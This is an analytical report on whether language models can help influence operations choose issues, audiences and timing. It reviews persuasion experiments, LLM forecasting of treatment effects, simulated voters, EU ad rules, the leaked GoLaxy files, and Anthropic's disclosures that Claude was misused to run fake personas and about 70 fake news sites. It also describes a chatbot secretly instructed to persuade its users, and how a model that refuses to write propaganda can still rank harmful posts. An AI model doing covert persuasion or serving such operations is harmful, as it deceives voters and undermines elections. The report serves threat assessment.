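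In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the choice of issue mattered much more than tailoring. GPT-4's generic message moved opinion by 11.9 points on sanctions against China and by 1.1 points on renewable energy. Nearly everyone already supported renewable energy, which left little room for change, and a planner could have learned that from a poll. The comparison doesn't measure effects on votes. A voter may change their mind about China sanctions and still choose the same candidate, while a small change of opinion about a bridge toll might have more effect on the vote of someone who pays it every day.

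A few groups respond unusually strongly, as Working America found by experiment, and occasionally a simple rule can identify them. In the British conversations, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated an effect of 9.4 points on average and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A planner could improve on the average by more than half just by asking people what they think and targeting those who disagree, without a personality profile.

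The objection therefore applies most strongly to using thousands of personal details to choose messages, as Cambridge Analytica advertised. It applies less to choosing a district or an issue, where the differences can be large. A language model might help with those choices, but only if it can find differences that a poll and an electoral map don't already show.

### Whether stronger persuasion makes targets matter less

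Models have become much more persuasive since GPT-4. If a chatbot can convince almost anyone, a planner could skip careful targeting and start with whoever is easiest to reach.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with experienced human persuaders. In text conversations about British policy, the models moved opinion by about 14 points compared with a chat about something else. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Claude Opus 4.6 also increased charitable donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as canvassers did. The models' advantage seemed to come from the amount of information they could supply. When the researchers restricted a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it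 did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

The models were more persuasive than people in nearly every demographic and political group the researchers examined. The groups may still have moved by different amounts, because a model could beat a canvasser by six points both among people who are easy to persuade and among those who are not.

Whether stronger persuasion makes the choice of audience less important depends on how the extra effect is spread across groups. In Tarn, the toll message shifts 0.8 votes per 100 commuters and 0.2 per 100 pensioners. If a better message multiplied both figures by ten, to 8 and 2, commuters would still be four times as good a target, and choosing them over pensioners would gain ten times as many extra votes as before. If it instead added three votes per 100 in each group, giving 3.8 and 3.2, the choice would hardly matter.

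The British conversations provide some evidence about which is more realistic. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training they had tested, the estimated average effect rose from 9.4 to 15.9 points. Among people who had initially disagreed, it rose from 15.2 to 26.5. Their effect was about 1.6 times the average before the improvement and about 1.7 times afterwards, which looks much more like multiplying the effects than adding the same amount to each. This doesn't support the idea that better persuasion evens out the differences between audiences, though it is only one way of dividing people, and those who already agree have less room to move.

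Stronger persuasion is also harder to deliver to many people. The conversations that worked so well lasted a median of 14 minutes, and researchers paid people to take part. Suppose an operator contacts 100,000 people, one in 100 agrees to a long conversation, and one in ten of those changes their vote. That changes 100 votes. A post that all 100,000 people see would have the same effect if it changed one vote in 1,000. The operator's best targets may therefore be people willing to talk, who are not necessarily undecided or in the closest district.

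Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

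Participants had little exposure to the hidden persuasion. Four in ten never encountered the argument, although the researchers paid people to use the chatbot regularly and added economic news to prompt relevant conversations. When the argument did appear, it was usually a brief remark in a conversation about something else. Participants who received it shifted their views by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than those who had the open conversation.

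This experiment also included a small test of target selection. Before the hidden persuasion began, the researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. But the chatbot did not persuade them any more than the others, so an operator who had picked that group would apparently have gained nothing from the extra exposure, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest benefit.

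The choice of issue affected reach even more. Everyday money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A planner who wanted a chatbot to talk about abortion would have found almost no openings, however important the issue was to the election. These figures apply to a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot. Someone running fake accounts can raise any subject, but strangers can ignore those accounts.

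Timing also matters because persuasion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after a median of ten months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of the original. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways, but an operator with a limited number of conversations would want to hold them close to the vote. However, other campaigns are also competing for attention then, and open campaigns have found it hardest to change people's minds during that period.

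Better models have therefore weakened the case for tailoring, since a strong generic argument persuades nearly as well as a tailored one. Choosing the audience, the issue and the moment still matters as much as before, and if anything matters more when each conversation is more persuasive but few people will agree to have one.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

The European Union has restricted the kind of targeting that Cambridge Analytica sold. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, was adopted in March 2024, and most of it has applied since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if the data came directly from the person and that person gave explicit, separate consent to this use. The regulation forbids profiling people by sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion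 or ethnicity, even with consent. It also forbids using personal data to target anyone more than a year below voting age. Political advertisements must carry a label and identify who paid for them, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy them in the last three months before a vote.

Kogan's data would have failed this test, because most of it described people who had never taken his quiz. The regulation also rules out profiling by party, the sort of single characteristic that Tappin and colleagues used to get their 70% gain. A planner can still use public information to choose an issue or a moment. For example, someone who reads council minutes and decides to campaign about a bridge toll has not used any voter's personal data.

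Covert operations escape the regulation mainly because its rules depend on advertisers identifying themselves. An operator who hides behind a fake company will not ask for consent or fill in a truthful notice, and an operator in Moscow has little reason to fear a European fine. The regulation covers paid influencers, but the Romanian case showed that it can be hard to find out who paid them and for what. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the main rules took effect. This keeps honest campaigns off those platforms more reliably than it stops people who disguise their political advertisements as something else.

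Labels may not protect voters much even when they are accurate. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that messages matched to people's personalities kept a persuasive advantage. Also, most of the posts in the operations described so far were never sold as advertisements. The regulation exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and a fake account posing as a local driver appears to be doing that.

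## Tests of whether practitioners and models can predict what moves voters

An operator who chooses a message or an audience without running an experiment has to guess how people will react. Political consultants do this for a living, and a language model acting as a planner would have to do the same. Researchers have tested how well both guess, though mostly about messages rather than audiences.

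### Predictions by political professionals

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested 172 short messages that American campaigners had used, on 21 issues including legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and border security. The researchers showed messages to some of 23,167 survey participants and none to others, and compared the two groups' opinions to measure each message's effect. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects, and received about 86,000 predictions.

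Practitioners and members of the public both picked the more persuasive of two messages barely more often than the 50% expected from random guessing, so the practitioners' advice on which message to run was of little use. Practitioners did have a better idea of how hard persuasion is, since members of the public expected much larger effects than the messages had. Once the researchers allowed for that difference, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's.

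Lack of experience doesn't explain the result. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade, and Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 91% had helped develop messages. The most experienced practitioners and those who called themselves experts on an issue did no better than the rest. Because 72% of the sample were Democrats, the result is less certain for Republican consultants.

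Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* summarises an interview in which David Broockman said that the practitioners didn't agree with one another either. Stafford suspects that campaign staff, who tend to be younger and more political than swing voters, assume that what works on them works on everyone. That problem would presumably be worse for a foreign operator.

When forecasters disagree, averaging their forecasts can cancel out their mistakes. Suppose each of 100 forecasters makes predictions that correlate with the real effects at only 0.1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If their mistakes are independent, the average of their predictions correlates at about 0.7. Real forecasters share many of their mistakes, so the improvement is smaller in practice. Even so, matching a pool of experts is a much harder test for a model than matching a single consultant.

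Academics don't have a better record than consultants. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) examined five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists never did better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse.

Target selection depends on a different skill, predicting how effects will differ between groups. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports one of the few tests of this skill, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages promoting masks would work on Republicans and on Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But everyone overestimated the effects, especially for Democrats, whom the messages hardly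 moved. An organiser who relied on these forecasts could have spent half the budget on people who would not respond.

Working America's canvassing is still the best comparison of intuition with experiment in choosing an audience. Early experiments there found better audiences than polls and intuition had. Kalla and Broockman add that the groups Working America found early in the campaign remained persuadable up to election day. So in some elections there are groups that stay responsive long enough to be useful, and experienced organisers had missed them.

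### What campaigns gain by testing first

If professionals can't tell which messages are good, a campaign can test the messages. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that the company Swayable ran for 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 campaign videos or an unrelated public service announcement, and then said how they would vote. The researchers had every experiment of this kind that Swayable had run, so campaigns could not leave out the ones that failed.

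| Contests | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

These effects were measured with questions asked immediately after the video, and the effects on real votes would be much smaller. The spread of effects across advertisements was about half the average effect, so an advertisement better than five out of six others was about 50% more effective than a typical one.

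The researchers then looked for features that would have identified the better advertisements in advance. Assistants recorded features of each video such as its tone, who spoke in it, which emotions it appealed to and whether it cited facts. The only pattern that held across elections was that, in 2020, pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both presidential and other races, but this effect did not extend to how people said they would vote. Other features that seemed to work in 2018 failed in 2020. A language model trained on writing about past campaigns would have learned many rules like these. It might also find patterns that the researchers did not record, but those would need to be tested in the next election.

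Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues simulated how many votes a campaign could gain by testing its advertisements. They assumed that advertising costs $200 per vote gained, that each new advertisement costs $15,000 to make and that each survey participant costs $2.50. On those assumptions, a campaign should spend 10–13% of its media budget on tests. With a budget of $1 million, testing would add 1,581 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would have gained without it, an increase of about a third. With $5 million, it would add 15,197 to 25,000, or about 60%. These estimates depend on the advertisements that do best in surveys also doing best on television, which nobody has properly tested.

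A forecast could replace some of this testing if it were accurate enough. When an operator picks the most promising of several candidates, the gain over picking one at random is roughly

gain = accuracy of the forecast × lead of the best candidate × (spread of effects ÷ average effect)

Accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and real effects. The lead of the best candidate is the number of standard deviations by which it usually beats the average, about 1.54 when there are ten candidates. If the standard deviation of ten advertisements' effects is half their average effect, an advertisement chosen with a perfect forecast would be about 77% more effective than the average one. A forecast with a correlation of 0.3 would add 23%, and guessing would add nothing.

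That gain comes from choosing messages, so it counts towards content uplift. The formula also works for choosing audiences, but accuracy then means how well the planner predicts differences between audiences, and spread means how much their responses differ. Both could be low. In the Swayable experiments, average effects were somewhat larger for independents than for partisans and about the same for men and women. A planner needs groups whose responses differ by much more than that, and needs to know which groups they are.

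### Forecasts from GPT-4

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, ran the first large test of whether a model can forecast treatment effects. They assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, all preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans before seeing the data. They gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary participant, the text real participants had read and the question they had answered, and had the model predict the answer. They repeated this for many imaginary participants, with and without the text. The predicted effect was the average answer with the text minus the average answer without it.

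GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the 476 real ones at 0.85, and its predictions were at least as good as the human forecasters'. Among studies that were unpublished and could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90, so memory of published results is not a good explanation for its accuracy.

The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and the correlations again remained high for studies that nobody had posted before GPT-4's training ended. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, also did well, so an operator would not need an account with an AI company to get such forecasts.

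A correlation of 0.85 does not show that GPT-4 could choose well between two similar messages. Because the 70 experiments covered many subjects, a model could score highly by predicting that people change their minds easily about an unfamiliar trade policy and hardly ever about abortion, even if it could not predict which of two abortion messages would work better. The *Nature* paper's second archive is a tougher test of that ability, because each of its 15 megastudies, with 606 effects in all, compares many treatments for the same purpose. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

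This weakness matters less to an influence operation when it is choosing an issue than when it is choosing the wording. A model can score well on a varied archive by predicting which issues people will readily change their minds about, and someone deciding between a campaign on trade and a campaign on abortion needs that prediction. But the experiments mostly measured opinions and intentions, and an issue on which people readily change their minds may have no effect on whom they vote for.

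GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper. This does no harm if the operator only wants a ranking and every forecast is inflated equally, but it can mislead an operator who compares model forecasts with experimental results. In the invented country, Tarn was a better buy than Brannock because the toll message would move 0.5 votes per 100 people there. Suppose that figure was a model's forecast and the real one is 0.25, while the figure for Brannock came from a real experiment. Spending ten thousand crowns in Tarn would then give a 0.15% chance of changing the result, compared with 0.2% in Brannock, so the operator would have abandoned the obvious district for a worse one.

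Combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than forecasts from either alone. This suggests that the model and the people made different mistakes, so a model is more useful for supplementing a team's existing judgement than for replacing it.

The researchers also tested a harmful use, which was whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to pick out the most effective ones from an existing set. Safeguards that only stop a model from writing propaganda would not prevent this.

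### Later tests and field experiments

Forecasting accuracy differs greatly between model generations. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had two models forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts were close to useless, correlating with the real effects at 0.07. GPT-4's correlated at 0.89, and the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts at 0.87. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so they may well forecast better than these studies show. However, GPT-4 already matched the experts on average effects, so newer models have less room to improve there than in predicting differences between groups.

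Training on real experiments is another way to improve the forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Their best model had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. In studies it had never seen, its predictions were 36% closer to the spread of people's real answers. This addresses one of the main complaints about simulated people, but a model that predicts the spread of answers well may still mispredict the effect of a message.

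Survey responses are also easier to predict than behavior outside surveys. *The AI interviewer* cites a test in which a model predicted, with about 78% accuracy, the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments, which observe people in their ordinary lives. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes the results of similar work with GPT-4 as highly uneven, and worse for studies on gender or outside the West. The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common outcome occurred. If three quarters of the experiments had found a positive effect, always predicting one would have been right 75% of the time. The experiments were also published, so the model's training data may have included some of their results.

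*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026) repeated well-known decision experiments with simulated people. They reproduced the human result in all three experiments on individuals. In experiments on groups, the effect went in the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would match at least five of six directions about 11% of the time, so the group result is encouraging but weak. According to the paper, a model could also correctly predict that a way of presenting a choice makes people take more risks on average, "yet miss which respondents are most sensitive".

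### Why a perfect average can hide the best audience

That warning applies even when a model is accurate within every group. In the invented district of Corrie, half the voters live in a town that the new boundary added, and half live elsewhere. An operator has three possible messages. The numbers are votes moved per 100 people reached.

| Message | Real effect, new town | Real effect, rest of Corrie | Model's prediction for both |
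|---|---|---|---|
| Bus cuts | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| School closure | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Parking charges | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The model predicts the same effects in the new town as in the rest of Corrie, although people in the new town are twice as responsive. Anyone reading its scores would miss this error and conclude that it predicts both groups well. It gets the district average exactly right for every message, and within each group its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects because it puts the three messages in the right order and proportion.

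Suppose the operator can reach 10,000 people in only one half of the district. The model correctly recommends the message about buses but doesn't help choose the half, so the operator picks one at random. The message would yield 80 votes in the new town and 40 in the rest of Corrie, so a random choice yields 60 on average. If the model instead predicted 0.4 for the new town and 0.8 for the rest, its district average would still be perfect, but the operator would choose the wrong half every time and gain only 40 votes.

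A useful test would therefore grade the gap between groups:

gap = effect in one group − effect in the other

For the bus message, the real gap is 0.4 and the predicted gap is zero. High accuracy within each group, whether men and women or Democrats and Republicans, doesn't make up for getting this gap wrong. Bickley reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study and was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 could tell which group a given message would move most, though it is reassuring for researchers who worry about bias. The differences in accuracy suggest that forecasts may be less reliable for Black Americans, the main audience of the Russian operation in 2016.

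The most relevant figures come from Cui and colleagues' study of 154 psychology experiments, as summarised in *The AI interviewer*. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes, and an interaction is when that difference depends on something else, such as when a message works on commuters but not on pensioners. Many interactions in psychology have nothing to do with demographic groups, so the 47% doesn't measure how well a model would select targets. Some of the original interactions may also have been flukes, which an accurate forecaster would not reproduce. Still, the gap is what one would expect if models were much better at predicting average effects than how effects vary.

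Researchers test average effects partly because measuring differences between groups takes far more people. Experiments on opinions can be smaller than experiments on votes because opinions usually move further, but in most existing data the estimated differences between groups are still too uncertain to check forecasts against. A model might therefore already predict these differences well without anyone being able to prove it.

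### Simulated voters

Most of these forecasts use a method often called silicon sampling. A researcher describes a person to a model, typically by age, sex, race, education and party, and asks how that person would answer a survey question. A few thousand such descriptions simulate an electorate. A planner can then show the simulated voters a message, ask the question again and compare groups. The whole process takes minutes and requires no paid respondents.

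Simulated answers sometimes match real surveys well, and GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 came from such simulation. But *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes the practice as unreliable overall, and mainly studies how to use models' predictions to supplement real participants.

Simulated people are known to be too alike. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found this in GPT-3.5 in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, and an article from Stanford (2025) still listed reduced variety among the weaknesses of simulated participants, along with bias, a tendency to please the questioner and poor performance in new settings. This lack of variety hides the wavering voters a planner is looking for. Suppose four in five of the governing party's voters in Corrie rate their loyalty at 9 out of 10 and the rest at 4, for an average of 8. A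 model playing these voters might answer 8 every time. Its answers would match the survey average, but the planner couldn't tell from them that a fifth of the voters are wavering.

Stereotyping is the opposite fault, since it makes groups look more different than they are. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how likely they were to support real political messages, first neutrally and then in the role of a left-leaning or right-leaning person. The partisan roles pushed the ratings further apart, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques such as name-calling or appeals to emotion. This alone doesn't prove that the gap was wider than among real voters, but if it was, the model would tend to overlook people who disagree with their party on one issue. The 2008 Oregon campaign depended on such people, the senator's own supporters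 who favoured abortion rights.

Giving models more detail about each person has not solved the problem. Some researchers build "digital twins", models that each imitate one individual. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study which found that these twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate. A planner can tolerate errors about individuals if they go in different directions and cancel out across a large group, but a stereotype skews the predictions for everyone in the group the same way, so its errors don't cancel.

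A simulation can predict voters' answers fairly accurately and still misjudge how much a message changes them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) separates the error in people's predicted answers from the error in the predicted effect of a treatment. Suppose a message raises real support for a policy from 40% to 42%, and the simulation has it rising from 41% to 46%. The simulated answers are off by 1 and 4 points, but the simulated effect is 5 points instead of 2. Another simulation could put support 20 points too high both before and after the message and still get the effect right. Comparing simulated voters' answers with an opinion poll is the easiest check for a planner to make, but it provides little evidence that simulated voters will react to a message as real voters do.

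Conversations are harder still to simulate. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a claim with GPT-5 and report their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then partly reverted. The researchers then replaced the people with ordinary language models. Another model rated how human the participants seemed from 0 to 100, and gave real people 80 and simulated ones about 65. A crude persuader also changed the simulated people's beliefs too easily.

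Moore and colleagues did much better with a simulator that keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them after each message. It scored 81, about the same as real people, but the score measures how human the simulator looks to another model, which is quite different from predicting whom a message will move. They also found that the choice of simulator changed which AI persuader performed best. An operation that tuned its messages on simulated voters could end up with messages that persuade those voters much better than real ones.

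The researchers divided people into halves by how much they had moved, and sorting any results that way produces a high group and a low one. The division alone therefore doesn't show that half an audience is a much better target than the other half. To use the difference, a planner would have to recognise the movable half before the conversation starts.

### How far this goes towards finding leverage points

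The evidence is strongest for choosing an issue. A model that can forecast effects across many subjects can probably distinguish issues on which opinion is fixed from those on which it can change. In all these tests, however, the researchers supplied the messages and the model only predicted their effects. To find the bridge toll in Tarn, a planner has to come up with an issue that no national survey mentions, and then judge whether it could change votes as well as opinions. A good score at ranking a ready-made list is only indirect evidence of those abilities.

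Experiments have shown that some groups of voters are unusually responsive and that professionals overlook them. The results on interactions and the faults of simulated voters both suggest that a model could not find these groups either, even though it can forecast averages and was trained on far more text about voters than any consultant has read. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model named the most responsive group before an election and a field experiment then checked the choice.

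Persuasion experiments are even less useful for choosing place and timing. Most use national samples and treat every participant's vote as equally valuable, whereas a leverage point in a district election depends on where the votes are. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues found that advertisements did less to improve people's opinion of a candidate as election day approached, although they found no such pattern for vote choice. Anyone can look up this general tendency, but it does not help a planner foresee that a ferry company's announcement will turn a toll into an election issue.

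Models may also do worst on the targets that would be most valuable. Bickley warns that simulated respondents may be least reliable for new issues, fast-moving events and communities that are poorly represented online, and a non-obvious leverage point is likely to involve at least one of these. For example, nobody has run an experiment on tolls in Tarn for a model to learn from. The best counterargument is that current models can search for information, while the GPT-4 in these studies had only a short profile and a text. A model that had read a year of Tarn's council minutes might plausibly do much better, but this is an inference from reading ability, and reading more about voters has not made professionals good at predicting them.

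Most of these studies also compare models with people, which is the wrong comparison for a planner who could follow a simple rule instead. Bowen's behavioural scientists predicted less accurately than someone who assumed that nothing works. In target selection, the equivalent rules are to target the closest race or people who currently disagree. A model could match a hundred pooled experts and still choose targets no better than either rule does.

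## Companies that sell influence work with AI: GoLaxy and the networks run on Claude

Someone who wants to run an influence operation but can't judge what moves voters can hire a company that claims to know. Some of these companies now advertise that they use AI. Leaked files show what one of them, GoLaxy of Beijing, was offering the Chinese government. Others did part of their work with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, which banned them and published what it had observed.

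### What GoLaxy was selling

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, a former government technologist, a link to a collection of Chinese documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were, then showed them to Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin. An employee angry about pay and working conditions seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages that September. On the archive's web page, *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe GoLaxy as a company that harvests data, builds precise profiles and spreads AI propaganda on a large scale.

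Much of the collection is sales material and software specifications. One table sets a combined 2020 sales target of 42 million yuan, about $6 million, for five salespeople in the security department, but three of the five posts were still vacant. The company therefore had a strong incentive to make its product sound finished.

GoLaxy's product was the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. In a speech to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state institution that founded the company, GoLaxy's team said the system could follow political events in a region, identify the people behind them, help write messages, and post them through fake accounts. The team's main example was Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. From 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users, the team claimed to have identified more than 3,000 main participants in the debate over the law and more than 100 opinion leaders.

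A second version of the pitch gives the same totals for a much bigger search. In that version, the team also went through 9.66 million other Twitter users, and the 3,000 people were involved in either the security law or a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state. The two versions can't easily both be right, so the numbers are probably sales claims rather than accurate counts.

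In both versions, GoLaxy was looking for people who were already arguing, and its system was supposed to rebut them quickly. The rebuttals might reach a critic's followers, much as the fake accounts in Romania reached other candidates' viewers by commenting under their videos. But a prominent opponent of the security law is among the people in Hong Kong least likely to change their minds about it, and the pitch gives no method for finding anyone who might.

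According to its specification, the part of GoPro that analyses groups does less than the pitch claims. A user enters keywords, accounts, dates, platforms and places, and gets back a list of accounts with their followers, posts, activity and topics. The Internet Research Agency's staff collected roughly the same measures by hand in 2014. The database has fields for a person's birthday and email address but none for how likely that person is to be persuaded or to vote. GoLaxy also claimed to profile the psychology of groups, and Benson told The Record that the fake personas were "very, very tailored". Experiments on tailoring give little reason to expect much from this, even if it worked as advertised.

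GoLaxy's usual customers help explain why the system looks for critics. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026) places the company in a crowded Chinese market for monitoring public opinion. In 2016 the central government made official bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to online criticism, and courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began buying software to alert them to it. This software has to find a complaint before it spreads, so that officials can censor it or bury it in friendly comments. Abroad, they can usually only comment. Operations aimed at an election also often need to find people who haven't posted anything. Ohlberg suspects that assumptions from the domestic market make these products less effective in other countries.

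### Taiwan and the United States

GoLaxy's work on Taiwan came closer to target selection. The Taipei Times (2026), citing an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, reported that the company had built a database with detailed files on 170 politicians, about 23 million household registration records, and entries for 75 parties and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. Users could search for politicians from the more China-friendly "pan-blue" camp who controlled choke points in the political system, or for "pan-green" politicians organising campaigns against China in a particular place.

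A single committee chairman can hold up a law when millions of voters can't, so politicians in such positions offer a kind of leverage. Finding them takes a good directory, which GoLaxy seems to have had. The household records are less useful than one might expect from their number, because they show where people live but not how they might vote.

Another GoLaxy project was to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals. The swing group seems less useful to a planner than its name suggests, because people who appear in the news are mostly politicians and commentators, and GoLaxy had decided in advance that each group would contain at least 1,000 people. If only 300 people were really wavering, at least 700 of those in the swing group would be misclassified.

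GoLaxy was also tracking Taiwan's election campaign shortly before the vote in January 2024. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a report on 634,448 posts and replies from a single week. In December 2023 the company recommended messages that would exploit disagreements among Taiwanese. This was planning about issues and timing, and it drew on far more posts than a small team could read. It is less clear whether GoLaxy used this material well. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposes, kept the presidency but came out of the election weaker, and former officials and experts disagreed, according to The New York Times, about whether the Chinese effort had contributed.

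The material on the United States is less detailed. The New York Times counted profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and all those named in the documents were Republicans. GoLaxy also claimed to follow more than 2,000 political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The Online Citizen instead describes data on all members of the 117th Congress (2021 to 2023), which had 535 voting members, so someone probably misread the number 117. Neither account describes a plan for using the data. Former American officials told the Times they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy operation in the United States.

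### How much of it GoLaxy used

GoLaxy denied making a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and called itself an independent business with no government ties. After The New York Times contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. The denial of government ties is hard to believe, because GoLaxy claimed in its own pitch that the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence and the office for Hong Kong affairs were using parts of the system. Former American officials also said that US intelligence had confirmed the company's work for Chinese intelligence. However, Defense One (2025) notes that no public evidence confirms direct government control of the firm.

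GoLaxy had spies as customers, but that doesn't prove its software worked. The clearest example of its use is from the pandemic, when GoLaxy promoted Elon Musk's praise of China's response through fake Facebook accounts. This seems to have made little difference, and public anger later forced the Chinese government to drop its pandemic policy. The documents also describe GoLaxy spreading messages that played down opposition to the Hong Kong law. The New York Times could not establish whether GoLaxy's GoPro software had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically.

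Doublethink Lab linked four social media accounts to GoLaxy, two of them because the company's engineers followed or befriended the accounts. Ohlberg reports that the known accounts were at an early stage and not yet part of any sophisticated campaign, and that people still run most systems of this kind. GoLaxy had told the Academy much the same. It said it had only a few hundred fake accounts, complained about how much work they took to build up, and called the project the first step of a long march.

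Most of the leaked GoLaxy files that carry dates are older than the models the company could use now. GoLaxy has since added the Chinese model DeepSeek to its public platform, so its current products may be much better than the ones those files describe. Other firms are also active. Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's main intelligence agency found Chinese IT and marketing companies running fake news sites and accounts against the island in 2025.

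### A hundred personas run by a model

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a company selling influence operations had used Claude to run about 100 fake personas. Claude wrote for the personas and also decided when each should comment on, like or share a post. This was an early public case of a model making such decisions in a working operation.

Suppose the invented operator in Tarn has a persona who drives a delivery van and hates the bridge toll. The local paper posts a story about the toll and another about a football match. A model might have the driver complain under the first and like the second, so that he seems to have interests besides the toll. If each of 100 personas sees 20 posts a day and a person needs half a minute to decide how to respond to each, the decisions take nearly 17 hours a day, so Claude could do the work of two full-time employees.

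But the model makes these decisions after somebody has chosen Tarn and the toll. In the real network, people chose the clients, countries and issues, and those choices limited what the personas could achieve. Even perfectly timed comments would be wasted in a safe district like Ashwick. Deciding when to comment may get more people to read a message, so it is closer to delivery than to target selection.

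### Seventy fake newsrooms

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more influence operations that the company shut down since December 2025. The largest commercial one belonged to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. Claude wrote articles for the sites and rewrote real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

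LKM addressed people on six continents, especially in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and supported different sides in different countries. Anthropic concluded that its politics depended on who was paying. It suspected that at least one client had an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, because the sites published 318 articles about Congo, mostly in line with its government, and several sites ran nearly identical stories on the conflict within three minutes of each other. Those 318 articles are under 4% of the total, and the rest may have been work for other clients or filler to make the sites look like newsrooms.

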